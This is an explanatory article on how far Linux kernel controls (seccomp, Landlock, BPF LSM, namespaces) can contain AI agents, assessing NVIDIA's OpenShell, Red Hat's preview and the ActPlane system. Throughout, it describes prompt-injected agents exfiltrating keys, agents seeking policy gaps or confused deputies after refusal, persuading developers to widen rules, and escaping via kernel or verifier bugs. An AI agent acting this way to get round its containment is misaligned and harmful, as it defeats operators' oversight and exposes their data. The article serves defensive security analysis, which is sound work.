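# How far eBPF and Linux security modules can be trusted to contain AI agents

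## What the Linux kernel enforces, and what "unbypassable" would mean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing files, running commands or fetching web pages, and the surrounding software carries them out. Many agents run on Linux, often with all the rights of the person who started them. One place operators can limit the damage is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which runs with full privileges and mediates every program's access to files, memory, devices and network. An agent can read a file only if the kernel reads it on the agent's behalf, so a rule in the kernel holds regardless of what text the model has processed or which programming language it uses for its scripts. An instruction in the model's prompt gives no such assurance, and neither does a check in the agent's own software, which the agent may be able to edit.

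Linux has many facilities for enforcing rules of this kind, most of them older than AI agents. Vendors now combine them into sandboxes for agents, and sell some of these sandboxes as impossible to bypass. Whether that description is fair depends on exactly what the kernel checks and what we assume the agent is trying to do.

### One file access, from request to decision

Suppose an agent working on a software project under a developer's account runs a command that tries to read a file of private keys in the developer's home directory. The command runs as a process, which cannot access the disk directly. *A Practical, Lightweight, and Flexible Confinement Framework in eBPF* (Findlay, 2021) explains that common x86 processors have four privilege levels and that Linux generally uses two of them, level 0 for the kernel and level 3 for everything else. When a process needs something done at level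 0, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. In this case, it asks the kernel to open the file at a given path.

Seccomp is a kernel filter that limits which system calls a process may make, and it acts before the kernel starts to carry out a call. The filter receives the system call's number and arguments, then allows the call, makes it fail with an error, or kills the process. *bpfbox* (Findlay, Somayaji and Barrera, 2020) describes the original version, in which a process could only read and write files it already had open, respond to signals and exit. Any other call killed it. A later version lets programmers write their own rules. The paper's example of a filter that allows opening only specific files overstates what seccomp can do. The path reaches the filter as a memory address, and the filter cannot read the text stored there, so it cannot tell the key file from the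 project's README. Seccomp is useful for blocking entire system calls that the agent never needs. For example, Docker's default filter blocks the calls that manage kernel modules, which are pieces of code that extend the running kernel.

If the filter lets the call through, the kernel looks up the path one directory at a time. The result depends on the process's namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes a private view of one kind of resource, such as process numbers, network connections or the file tree. If the agent's view of the file tree leaves out the developer's home directory, the lookup fails because the file doesn't exist in that view, and the kernel never checks the file's permissions. Operators usually build these views by hand, mounting some directories and hiding others. Hackaday's *This Filesystem Is Born To Fail* describes a blunter tool planned for Linux 7.3, a pseudo-filesystem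 on which every operation returns "not supported".

If the file is visible, the kernel then compares the process's user and group with the file's permission bits, which set whether its owner, its group and everyone else may read, write or execute it. The agent runs under the developer's user ID and the developer owns the keys, so the check passes. Findlay regards it as a fundamental fault in the Unix model that a process may do anything with any file its user owns, even if the file has nothing to do with the program. An agent that a developer starts from a terminal has this access by default.

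Root, the administrator's account, has traditionally been able to override file permission bits. Linux divides root's powers into separate privileges called capabilities, one of which lets a process override file permissions. A process running as root without that capability is still subject to the permission bits, which is why container software strips most capabilities from the root user inside a container.

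The kernel consults the Linux security module, or LSM, only after the ordinary permission checks pass. Kernel developers have placed calls, known as hooks, throughout the kernel just before sensitive operations take effect. An LSM, such as SELinux or AppArmor, is kernel code that runs at these hooks and can refuse the operation. By the time the hook for opening a file runs, the kernel has resolved the path to an actual file, so the module can base its decision on the file itself. An LSM can refuse a request that the permission bits allow, but it can't approve one that failed earlier, because the hook never runs. It also applies to root, which is the point of what Findlay and colleagues call mandatory access control. If the policy confines the agent's processes to the project directory, the open fails and the agent can't read the keys.

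If a request passes all these checks, the kernel gives the process a number that stands for the open file, and later reads use that number. Much therefore depends on the checks made when the file is opened. Landlock, a different kind of LSM, does not recheck files that a process had open before its restrictions began, so whoever starts the agent has to be careful about which open files it inherits.

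A container is built mostly from these same parts. It is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have a separate view of the system. According to Findlay and colleagues, Docker uses namespaces to create that view and a facility called cgroups to ration memory and processor time. It then drops capabilities, applies a seccomp filter, and often adds AppArmor or SELinux. Findlay and colleagues judge the resulting separation to be "hardly more" than that between ordinary Unix processes. Findlay opens his thesis with "Virtualization is not confinement", meaning that hiding things from a process is different from limiting what it can do.

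User namespaces let an ordinary user hold root-like capabilities inside a limited environment, where they apply only to resources that belong to that environment. Containers can then run without real root rights, but ordinary processes can also reach parts of the kernel that only root could reach before, along with any bugs in them.

### BPF LSM and Landlock

Until recently, anyone who wanted a kind of policy that SELinux or AppArmor could not express had to write kernel code. Few people did, according to Findlay and colleagues, because kernel modules cost a lot to develop and maintain, a small error in one can be catastrophic, and many organisations refuse to run products that include one.

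eBPF offers another way. It is a Linux facility for loading small checked programs into the running kernel to observe, filter or control what happens there. Its ancestor, BPF, appeared in 1993 as a fast way of picking out network packets on BSD Unix, and seccomp filters still use that older form. In 2014 Alexei Starovoitov and Daniel Borkmann merged a major rewrite into Linux, with a richer instruction set and access to selected kernel functions. A privileged user submits the program. The verifier, the part of the kernel that examines an eBPF program before it runs, rejects it unless it can show the program to be safe. The kernel then translates the program into native machine code and attaches it to some event.

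With BPF LSM, that event is an LSM hook. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) gives an example program that attaches to the hook that runs when a process asks to change the protection on a region of its memory. The program refuses the change if the region lies inside the heap, where a process keeps most of its working data. An administrator can load or remove such a policy on a running machine without rebooting or installing a new kernel.

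The prototype bpfbox confined programs with fewer than 2,000 lines of kernel-side code. It slowed a web server by about 8.4% when it raised an alert on every security operation, slightly less than AppArmor in a similar set-up. Findlay and colleagues write that implementation errors in bpfbox "will not harm the system", thanks to eBPF's safety guarantees. This is true only if the verifier works correctly, and it concerns only harm to the kernel. A program can pass the verifier and still enforce the wrong policy, because the verifier does not check which files an agent should be allowed to read.

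Landlock lets an unprivileged process restrict itself. Salaün (2024), who created the module, points out in *Landlock* that many access controls on Linux are available only to the administrator. Somebody then writes the policy separately from the program it governs, and the policy ends up broader than necessary. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page states the goal as restricting "ambient rights", such as access to the whole filesystem or network, for a set of processes. The process lists the access it will still need, and the kernel enforces that list on it and on every process it later starts. The process can add restrictions later but cannot remove them.

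With Landlock, the sensible arrangement is for the launcher to restrict itself and then start the agent, which inherits the restrictions. This doesn't require root, so it avoids one risk of BPF LSM, which is that an attacker might take over the privileged loader. But Landlock only applies to processes that request restrictions or inherit them, so it depends on a trustworthy program acting first.

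### A test from 1972

The standard for judging mechanisms like these comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson called a trustworthy control for this purpose a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. An implementation must be tamper-proof, must always be invoked, and must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

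Linux does fairly well on invocation because a process cannot access a file without going through the kernel, so some check always runs. But LSM hooks may not cover every path through the kernel, because developers place them by hand and must add more as the kernel grows.

Whether these controls are tamper-proof depends on a process's privileges. An unprivileged process has no legitimate way to alter an SELinux policy or a BPF LSM program. A privileged one may, and the Linux kernel documentation describes detaching an LSM program as a routine operation. An agent with root on the host can therefore detach the BPF LSM program meant to contain it, unless another rule blocks this.

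Linux fails the requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely. Anderson illustrated the problem with GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. But the operating system's own code ran with that check suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it was far too large to analyse completely, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software.

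Nearly the same dilemma applies to Linux. A determined team could read all of Landlock in a week or two. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, reports that tests cover 91.6% of its 2,571 lines. But Landlock acts only where the rest of the kernel calls it, and it doesn't limit what the rest of the kernel does to memory. If only Landlock counts as the monitor, most of the privileged code on the machine runs outside it, and counting the kernel as the monitor would mean verifying the whole kernel.

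The kernel is also very large. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) cites a Phoronix count from the start of November, which found about 41.6 million lines in the source tree. About 31.4 million of those are code, and the rest are comments and blanks. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) reports that the total had doubled since 2015. Counts vary with the method, and Linux Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* gives a higher figure for an earlier release.

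These totals overstate the problem for any one machine. The driver for AMD graphics chips alone accounts for nearly 6.4 million lines, and a server without such a chip never runs them. But even if a machine uses only one line in twenty, that is still about 1.6 million lines, more than five times Anderson's upper figure for GCOS. The gap is wider in instructions, since a line of C usually compiles to several. Developers also added nearly half a million lines in the few weeks before that November count, so anyone who verified the kernel would soon have to start again.

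The hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold, and so must be verified, are now called the trusted computing base. For a kernel policy on an agent, this base includes the processor, the firmware and the kernel with every module it has loaded. BPF LSM adds the verifier, the translator to machine code and whatever program loads the policy. Findlay also includes every process that runs as root and every program file that gives root rights to whoever runs it. Even if a vendor's sandbox is only a few thousand lines of careful code, its guarantee depends on this entire base.

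### Three threats behind one word

Kernel controls can still be useful if they fail a test this severe. Anderson found that the controls in commercial systems of his day existed "to contain accidents or errors", because their designers had never considered that a user might attack the system. They contained accidents fairly well. "Unbypassable" can obscure a similar distinction, because it can mean that a control resists an agent that makes ordinary requests, one that searches for gaps in the policy, or one that attacks the kernel. Evidence for one of these provides little support for the others.

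Most agent failures probably involve no ingenuity. A model may misread its task and try to delete the wrong directory, or follow instructions on a web page to collect passwords and send them somewhere. In both cases the agent's process makes ordinary system calls, and kernel enforcement works about as well as its advertisers say. The hook runs whether the request comes from a shell command or a freshly written script, and text that persuades the model has no effect on the hook. But the kernel checks only access, not purpose, so an agent allowed to read source code and contact a code-hosting site can publish that code without breaking any rule.

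An agent that responds to a refusal by trying other ways to finish its task is harder to contain. Even if the kernel enforces the policy perfectly, whoever wrote the policy may have left gaps. For example, the policy might block the agent from opening the key file but allow it to contact a background service outside the sandbox that has wider rights and will fetch the file on request. Security researchers call such a service a confused deputy. The policy might also cover files thoroughly but leave network access unrestricted.

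Gaps like these are normal. Findlay argues that container policies are complicated to write and overly permissive in practice because of the patchwork of mechanisms, and Salaün makes a similar criticism of policies that administrators write at a distance from the program. Calling a sandbox "unbypassable" by an agent that searches for gaps therefore means claiming that its policy is complete. That claim can hold only for a specific policy on a specific machine, because the services running outside the sandbox differ between machines.

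A vendor also can't prove that a product is unbypassable by reporting that a strong attacker failed to bypass it. Anderson's contemporaries already employed "tiger teams" to break into systems, and he wrote that none he knew of had failed so far. If such a team found nothing, he wrote, one could say only that "the security state of the system is unknown".

An agent can also attack the kernel itself. In an attack called privilege escalation, the agent makes a request that triggers a bug in kernel code and uses the bug to gain rights that the system did not grant. In the worst case, it can then write to the kernel's own memory, and all the mechanisms described above fail together.

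These mechanisms fail together because they all depend on kernel memory. It holds each process's user ID, capabilities, seccomp filter, namespaces, SELinux label and Landlock restrictions, as well as the eBPF programs and the tables in which they look up their rules. All kernel code, including these programs, runs at privilege level 0, and Findlay notes that the kernel's address space maps all physical memory. Nothing at that level separates the code that enforces the rules from code with a bug. An attacker who controls the kernel can rewrite this data so that each check runs as usual but returns the wrong result. The attacker can also read a file's contents directly from memory, without making a system call that a filter or hook could catch.

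Anderson (1972) argued in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that when a whole operating system runs with total privilege, every part of it must be correct for any of its protection to withstand a malicious user. The same applies to the Linux kernel, where a flaw in a graphics driver with no security role can undo SELinux.

If a sandbox combines seccomp, Landlock and BPF LSM, and one policy misses an operation, the other two may still catch it. None of them can contain an attacker who already controls the kernel. They can help prevent an attacker from gaining that control, because a seccomp filter that blocks a system call also blocks access to kernel bugs through that call. But these mechanisms are also kernel code and have their own bugs. Findlay and colleagues say that researchers have found vulnerabilities in every major Linux confinement implementation, and list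 examples from seccomp, AppArmor, SELinux and Docker.

A defense against an attacker who controls the kernel has to run outside that kernel. Anderson described one such design, already in use on some IBM machines at the time, in which a small control program shares out the hardware and each user gets a virtual machine with its own operating system. The microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel and few emulated devices, is a modern version. Anderson's main reservation was that separate machines might restrict data sharing too much for some uses, and an agent whose job is to edit files on the developer's own computer has this problem.

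## OpenShell and ActPlane: kernel enforcement built for AI agents

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or message that an agent will read. If the model follows them, safeguards that rely on its judgement fail, but the kernel's checks still run. This is the best argument for using the kernel to contain agents, as two recent systems do. NVIDIA's OpenShell combines existing kernel mechanisms into a sandbox and adds a network proxy. ActPlane, a research system, uses eBPF to track what an agent has already read and run, so the kernel can apply rules about sequences of actions.

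### How OpenShell divides the work

OpenShell is open source. In November 2026, *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026) announced that NVIDIA was contributing OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a nonprofit within the Linux Foundation. According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, a gateway stores policies and creates sandboxes, and a supervisor in each sandbox starts the agent as a restricted process.

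Suppose a coding agent reads a poisoned web page that tells it to find the developer's private keys and send them to a stranger's server. Landlock blocks the first step. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes a default policy that lets the agent read system directories such as /usr and /etc, gives it full access to /sandbox and /tmp, and blocks everything else. That includes the developer's home directory, so the agent can't open the key file.

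The sandbox runs in a network namespace whose only link leads to a proxy, so a program that ignores its proxy settings has nowhere else to connect. The proxy checks each connection's destination, port and program against the policy, and refuses any that the policy doesn't list. It identifies the program from the path that the kernel reports and keeps a fingerprint of the file, so it refuses connections from a program that has replaced an approved one. The kernel guarantees only that traffic goes to the proxy, so the network policy still depends on the proxy, an ordinary program, making the right decision.

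In OpenShell, seccomp mainly protects the other two mechanisms. The agent runs as an unprivileged user, and the seccomp filter blocks system calls for mounting filesystems, reading other processes' memory, creating user namespaces and loading eBPF programs. The agent therefore can't use eBPF to run its own code in the kernel.

The supervisor applies these restrictions in a fixed order because each step removes powers that earlier steps needed. It sets up the network while it still has privileges, moves the new process into the namespace, switches to the unprivileged user, applies Landlock, and finally installs the full seccomp filter.

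OpenShell also keeps some secrets out of the sandbox. The agent sends its model requests to a local address, and the gateway adds the model provider's access key, so the agent never has the key and can't leak it.

The defaults are weaker than this description suggests. If the host's kernel lacks Landlock, or the supervisor can't open one of the configured paths, the sandbox starts without those restrictions and logs a high-severity warning. The proxy can also check individual web requests, for example allowing an agent to read from a service but not delete anything. By default, it only logs violations of these rules and forwards the request, so an operator who never changes the settings could easily believe that a rule is blocking requests when it isn't. NVIDIA documents a stricter setting for each of these defaults, and recommends running the web rules in logging mode first so that they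 don't break the agent's work.

The supervisor's position also matters, since NVIDIA's central claim is that enforcement happens outside the agent's reach. *How OpenShell Works* describes a supervisor inside every sandbox workload, as the parent of the agent's process. However, NVIDIA (2026) describes a supervisor that runs completely separately from the sandbox in an October post on its reference architecture. A separate supervisor is the better design, because an agent that broke out of its restrictions would not share a sandbox with a process that has the supervisor's privileges.

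### What Red Hat ships

Red Hat includes OpenShell in OpenShift AI 3.5, its platform for running AI systems, as a developer preview, meaning early software that it doesn't support in production. It plans a more mature "Tech Preview" for version 3.6. The installation guide uses OpenShell 0.0.85. Red Hat says that no single control is sufficient, and it combines several. Landlock, seccomp and network namespaces form the bottom layer, with the proxy's policy engine above them. Red Hat then adds filters on the content of prompts and tool calls, a tool that tests agents against known attacks, and signed software images for popular coding agents.

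However, Red Hat overstates what seccomp can do when it says that the filter stops the agent from running unexpected programs. A seccomp filter can't read paths, so it can't tell an expected program from an unexpected one. Landlock can stop the agent from running files outside the permitted directories, but the default policy gives full access to /sandbox and /tmp, which presumably includes running programs that the agent has written there.

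The most unusual part of the preview is a "policy advisor". Nobody knows in advance every site an agent will need, so the sandbox starts with no outside access. When the proxy blocks a connection, its reply identifies the missing rule, and the agent can propose a narrow new one. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the proposal.

Operators can also turn on automatic approval, in which a formal checker tests whether a new rule would add any of four risks. The first two are access to internal or cloud-management addresses, and an uninspectable connection to a host for which the agent has credentials. The other two are letting a program use credentials at a new destination, and letting it make a new type of request at a destination where it can already use them. If the checker finds none of these risks and raises no other security notes, the rule takes effect without human review.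 These checks are sensible, but none considers what data the agent would send.

### How ActPlane follows information

OpenShell's kernel rules treat each request separately. Landlock can refuse access to a file, but it doesn't track what the process did earlier. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how often this limitation matters to developers. They collected the coding-agent instruction files from 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 rules. About 16% of the rules depended on the order of events, such as "run tests before committing", or on where data had come from, such as a ban on sending the contents of a password file over the network.

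ActPlane enforces such rules by attaching labels to processes, files and network endpoints. A label on an object means that information from a particular source may have reached it. Suppose a rule forbids sending anything from the project's password file off the machine, and the agent runs a program that reads the file. The eBPF engine labels the program's process. If the process writes a temporary file, that file gets the label, and so does any process that later reads it. When one of these processes tries to connect to an outside server, the engine finds the label and blocks the connection. Renaming the file or passing the data through three scripts doesn't get around the rule, as long as ActPlane watches the operation used at each step.

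The engine enforces rules about order by recording events. For example, it can record that the project's tests passed and discard that record if somebody later edits the source code. Commits then fail until the tests pass again.

A rule can block an operation through BPF LSM before it happens, kill the process just afterwards, or let the operation proceed and send the agent a message. Killing the process is weaker than blocking because the operation that triggered the rule may already have happened. When a rule fires, the agent also receives an explanation, such as a reminder to run the tests first, whereas an ordinary sandbox returns only "permission denied".

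Unusually, ActPlane lets agents write many of their own rules, because the agent working on a project knows which command runs the project's tests. To keep this safe, a privileged process loads the important rules before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions later but can't remove or weaken the ones it inherited, much as with Landlock. A manipulated agent could decline to add restrictions, but the original rules would still apply.

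### What the ActPlane tests found

Zheng and colleagues first tested whether ActPlane catches violations that other safeguards miss. They took 38 rules from 15 projects and had a coding agent produce five short work sessions for each rule, 190 in all. Two of the five sessions obeyed the rule, though one of them was designed to look like a violation. The other three broke it by calling a tool directly, by running a script that performed the forbidden action, or by hiding that action inside something that looked harmless. They replayed each session, let the tested agent continue for up to five more steps, and had a language model judge the outcome. A violation counted as resolved only if the system noticed it and the agent then tried to comply.

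| Safeguard | Correct outcomes, of 190 | Violations resolved, of 114 | Wrongful interventions, of 76 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model that reviews each tool call | 92 | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 86 | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks information between tool calls | 93 | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 102 | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 144 | 86 | 18 |

A safeguard that never intervened would get 76 outcomes right, and the first three safeguards did only slightly better. They did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but almost never caught hidden ones, because they monitor only the agent's request to run a tool, not what the tool then does. ActPlane's hooks monitor the resulting file and process operations. These results are good evidence for putting checks in the kernel.

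The score of 144 measures persuasion as well as containment, though. ActPlane's kernel component detected about the same share of violations with explanations (77%) as without them (75%). But the agent complied after 98% of detections when it got an explanation, and after 31% when it got only a refusal. The 77% matters more for containment, so about a quarter of violations went undetected in a test where nobody was attacking the kernel. Most of the problems came from the rules, which another model had translated from English. When the researchers showed that model what it had missed and let it revise the rules once, ActPlane resolved 26 of the 28 failures.

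A second test used OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 workplace tasks that can lead an agent to do harm, such as leaking passwords or tampering with financial records. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these and missed 28. It also intervened in about 40 of the 255 tasks (16%) that the agent had completed safely without it. About a third of its interventions were therefore in tasks that had been safe without it, which would annoy anyone using it for daily work.

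That test provides limited evidence about prompt injection, because a model wrote the rules for each task after reading the task description, which often named the files or commands involved in the harm. In a real injection, the attacker's instructions arrive after the rules are in place, so whoever writes the rules has to anticipate them.

ActPlane has little effect on speed. With 32 rules loaded, replaying an agent's recorded work took 1.9% longer, and compiling the Linux kernel, which starts many processes and opens many files, took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%. Opening a file took about 13 microseconds instead of 0.6, but an agent typically waits several seconds for each response from its model. No rule fired in any of these runs, so the figures include the time spent checking rules but not the time spent handling violations.

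### Which threat each promise covers

Most of the makers' promises concern agents that someone has manipulated into misbehaving, and these promises are largely accurate. Red Hat says companies need boundaries that a language model "cannot negotiate with". NVIDIA says on its product page that model output cannot influence enforcement. This is true of Landlock and seccomp in OpenShell, because the supervisor locks in their rules before the agent starts.

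It is less true of the network rules, which the agent can ask to have changed. Red Hat's page says that the policy advisor "handles the negotiation". A manipulated agent could give a plausible reason for needing a new site, and a tired developer might accept it. Red Hat answers that the developer approves a precisely written rule and should treat the agent's reasoning only as context. That helps, but the developer still has to judge whether the agent needs the site.

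NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026) says that seccomp "cannot be overridden" by ordinary code inside the container. As long as the kernel works correctly, this also applies to an agent that deliberately looks for a way out, because a process cannot remove its own filter. The agent could still achieve its aim through operations the filter allows.

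On the same page, NVIDIA makes the stronger claim that these mechanisms "cannot be bypassed through container escape techniques". It reasons that an agent that leaves its container's namespace is still bound by its Landlock rules. This holds for an escape that leaves the kernel intact, but it gives no assurance if the agent exploits a kernel bug or gets a service outside the sandbox to act for it.

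Another NVIDIA post, *How Autonomous AI Agents Become Secure by Design With NVIDIA OpenShell*, makes the broadest promise, that an agent can't leak credentials or private data "even if compromised". The post later adds that data can leave the sandbox if the policy allows it. Since most useful agents need some network access, this exception covers a large share of real deployments.

Another vendor, Tigera, is more cautious. Its *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents* claims only that eBPF controls are "hard for the agent to tamper with", and says that the controls can't interpret a prompt or edit the contents of an encrypted request. Both statements seem about right.

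OpenShell's own code has also had serious flaws. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's record of a sandbox escape in OpenShell for Linux, published on 25 August 2026 with a severity of 9.9 out of 10. NVIDIA classes the flaw as an uncontrolled search path, meaning the software looks for a file it needs in a place an attacker may control. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) describes a second flaw of the same severity, in which the interface that creates sandboxes failed to reject some dangerous inputs.

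The flaws are more likely to be in the software that sets up Landlock and seccomp, which needs considerable privileges to do so. Neither class of flaw suggests that Landlock or seccomp itself malfunctioned. Both flaws affect versions from 0 up to 0.0.33, which almost certainly include the releases that NVIDIA was promoting in March. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) urged users to install the updates. The version in Red Hat's preview is outside the affected range.

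### The gap between a policy and its purpose

A policy usually only approximates what its author wanted. Of the rules that Zheng and colleagues collected, ActPlane could enforce about 45% by watching operations. Another 38% required inspecting file contents, and 17% concerned things like the agent's reasoning or tone. Many of the rules about observable operations were also incomplete as written. For example, "Do not update dependencies without approval" is clear to a person, but the kernel can't detect whether anyone gave approval.

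This gap is most dangerous when the agent has legitimate access to a service. An agent allowed to upload code to a hosting site could follow an injected instruction to put the company's private code in a public project there. The kernel's and the proxy's checks would pass, because the destination and the program are both on the list. NVIDIA acknowledges the problem in its documentation, calling each allowed endpoint "a potential data exfiltration path".

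A rule about individual web requests can narrow the gap. If the agent only needs to download code, the proxy can refuse uploads. But if uploading is part of the job, the proxy would have to tell a good upload from a bad one, and the two may differ only in what the developer intended.

NemoClaw, an NVIDIA package that runs the OpenClaw assistant inside OpenShell, had a similar problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24222* (2026) describes a flaw, published in April, in how versions before 0.0.18 prepared their sandboxes. It left some of the host's environment variables (settings that often include passwords and access keys) readable from inside the sandbox. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent read them and send them out. The agent didn't need to defeat a kernel check, because the set-up had failed to restrict the data.

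ActPlane's labels bring a policy closer to its purpose, since they can distinguish a connection made before reading a secret from one made afterwards. However, they record only that a program read a file, not what it took from the file. A program that checks one harmless setting in a password file gets the same label as a program that copies the whole file, so a strict rule has to block both from sending data. Labels also accumulate over a long session, and Zheng and colleagues warn that objects can become too restricted to use.

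In some of the 28 unsafe tasks that ActPlane missed, the harm was in a chat message or the text of a file, neither of which ActPlane inspects. In others, the agent uploaded a file to a service or changed a database running in another container. The rules for these cases were written for the right outcome, but the change happened inside the service, where ActPlane had no hook.

### Neither system has faced a kernel attack in a published test

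Zheng and colleagues exclude kernel compromise and theft of the privilege needed to load eBPF programs from their threat model. None of their tests involved an agent trying to exploit the kernel. They list ActPlane's trusted computing base as its eBPF engine (about 1,800 lines of code) and the rules loaded before the agent starts, but that list is complete only if the agent never attacks the rest of the kernel.

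NVIDIA's security documentation and Red Hat's account of the preview don't describe any such test of OpenShell, and if one exists elsewhere, it isn't easy to find. In its overview, NVIDIA lists privilege escalation among the threats OpenShell addresses, and says that the unprivileged user account and seccomp "block escalation paths". The paths it names are administrator commands, programs that run with their owner's rights, and dangerous system calls. Blocking these is worthwhile, but an agent still has to open files, start processes and send network traffic, each of which runs a lot of kernel code that might contain a bug.

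NVIDIA offers ways to put part of the defence outside that kernel. According to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers*, OpenShell can run a sandbox in a microVM for workloads that need a stronger boundary than a container. The October architecture also adds monitoring on a separate processor in the network hardware, which NVIDIA says can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation. This monitor could keep working after an agent had taken over the host's kernel, but it would have to detect the violation from the traffic that reaches it.

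## How the eBPF verifier works, and three of its errors

ActPlane's engine and every BPF LSM policy run as eBPF code inside the kernel. Nothing at the kernel's privilege level would stop a faulty program from overwriting other data, so both rely on the verifier to check their code before it runs. Rosucci (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of eBPF Security Risks in the Linux Kernel*, describes this as a trade-off. The verifier does a lot of analysis once, at load time, so the program needs few checks while running and is about as fast as ordinary kernel code. But if the analysis is wrong, there is often nothing to catch the mistake later.

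### How the verifier examines a program

An eBPF program has ten general registers, each holding one 64-bit value, and an eleventh that points to its stack, a small scratch area. It can also use maps, which are tables that it shares with software outside the kernel. A policy for an agent might keep its list of permitted files in a map.

The verifier first checks how a program's instructions connect. According to the kernel documentation's page *eBPF verifier*, it rejects programs that contain loops or unreachable instructions. Since Linux 5.3, however, the verifier has accepted loops that it can show will end, Rosucci writes.

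It then simulates the program one instruction at a time, along each path. It has no real input yet, so it keeps a record of what each register might contain and updates the record after every instruction.

The record includes a type. When the program starts, one register holds a pointer (a memory address) to information about the event that triggered the program. The other general registers are empty, and the verifier rejects a program that reads one of them before writing to it. Copying a pointer gives another pointer of the same type, but adding two pointers gives a plain number, which the program can't use as an address. For each instruction that reads or writes memory, the verifier checks that the register used for the address holds a suitable pointer and that the access stays inside the memory that pointer refers to.

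Looking up a map entry that doesn't exist returns null, the address zero. The verifier therefore gives the result of a lookup the type "map value or null". The program has to test the result for null before using it. On the path where the result isn't null, the verifier changes the type to an ordinary pointer. Until then, the program may not do arithmetic on it.

When a register holds a number, the verifier records the smallest and largest values it could have. It keeps these bounds for the whole register and separately for the lower 32 bits, because some instructions use only that half. In both cases it keeps one pair of bounds for the bits read as an unsigned number and another for the bits read as a signed number, which can be negative, so each register has eight bounds.

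The verifier also records which bits of a register it knows, using two numbers called the value and the mask. A 1 in the mask means the bit is unknown, and a 0 means the bit is known and the value gives it. For example, a value of 4 and a mask of 3 are 100 and 011 in binary, so the leftmost of the three bits is 1 and the other two are unknown. The register could therefore hold 100, 101, 110 or 111, which are 4, 5, 6 and 7.

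Known bits can describe patterns that a range cannot, although a range would describe those four numbers equally well. In an example from the documentation, a program reads one byte, which lies between 0 and 255, and multiplies it by 14. The result is at most 3,570, and its lowest bit must be 0 because 14 is even. The verifier uses known bits like this one to check that memory accesses are aligned, meaning that they start at an address that is a multiple of the required number.

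The verifier uses conditional tests in the program to narrow the range of values a register may hold. In Rosucci's example, a register holds a number between 10 and 30, and the program tests whether it is greater than 20. The verifier splits its analysis into two paths, one where the register holds 21 to 30 and one where it holds 10 to 20. It saves one path for later and continues with the other. If a second register holds a copy of the same number, the verifier narrows that register's range too.

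Following every path separately would be impractical, because each test can double the number of paths. Twenty tests in a row could produce more than a million. The verifier avoids this by pruning. It saves its records at certain points in the program, and when another path reaches the same point, it compares the new record with the saved ones. Suppose it has already shown that the rest of the program is safe if a register holds anything from 0 to 10. If another path arrives with 3 to 5 in that register and everything else the same, the verifier can stop following it. When it compares records, it can also ignore registers that the rest of the program never reads.

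### What makes a verifier unsound

The verifier's records are often too broad. This doesn't harm the kernel, but it sometimes makes the verifier reject a safe program. In another of the documentation's examples, a program reads a byte, sets the bit worth 64, and adds 1. The result must be between 65 and 256. But the addition can carry from one bit to the next, so the known-bits record ends up with nine unknown bits, which allow anything from 0 to 511. The separate bounds are tighter here, but even the known-bits record alone always includes the real number. An analysis is called sound if its records always include the real value.

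A record that is too narrow is much worse. For example, a program might calculate which slot to read in an array of eight, numbered 0 to 7. If the verifier's record puts the index between 0 and 7, the verifier accepts the program without further checks, because every index in that range is inside the array. But if a mistake in one of the verifier's arithmetic rules made the record too narrow, the index could be 8 when the program runs. The program would then read whatever lies just past the array, and the processor would not block the read, because kernel code is allowed to read that memory.

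One stray read may do little damage. But an attacker who writes the program and can control how far the real number differs from the recorded one may be able to read and change other kernel data, and so undo every other restriction.

When a program adds a number to a pointer, the verifier may insert an instruction that checks at run time that the result stays within a limit. Rosucci writes that kernel developers introduced these checks to reduce the damage from verifier bugs and from attacks that exploit the processor's speculative execution, and have tightened them over several versions. However, the verifier calculates the limit itself, so the check isn't fully independent.

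### CVE-2021-3490: outdated bounds

Linux 5.7, released in 2020, gave the verifier explicit bounds for the lower half of each register. The verifier must update these bounds after every instruction that changes the lower half. *CVE-2021-3490* (Cascardo, 2021) announced that it failed to do so for the 32-bit versions of AND, OR and XOR, which combine two numbers bit by bit.

The old bounds therefore stayed in place after the number had changed. As a simplified example, suppose a register holds 4 and the program combines it with 8 using OR, which gives 12. If the verifier's upper bound is still 4, it would treat the result as a valid index for the eight-slot array. Because the verifier uses each part of its record to refine the others, one outdated bound can also make the other parts wrong.

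Manfred Paul found the error while working with Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which collects vulnerability reports from outside researchers. He showed that it could let a program read and write kernel memory outside its bounds. NVD's *CVE-2021-3490*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, adds that an attacker could use this to run arbitrary code. Linux 5.7 introduced the AND and OR errors, and a later change introduced the XOR error. Developers fixed all of them during work on Linux 5.13 and added the fix to versions 5.12.4, 5.11.21 and 5.10.37.

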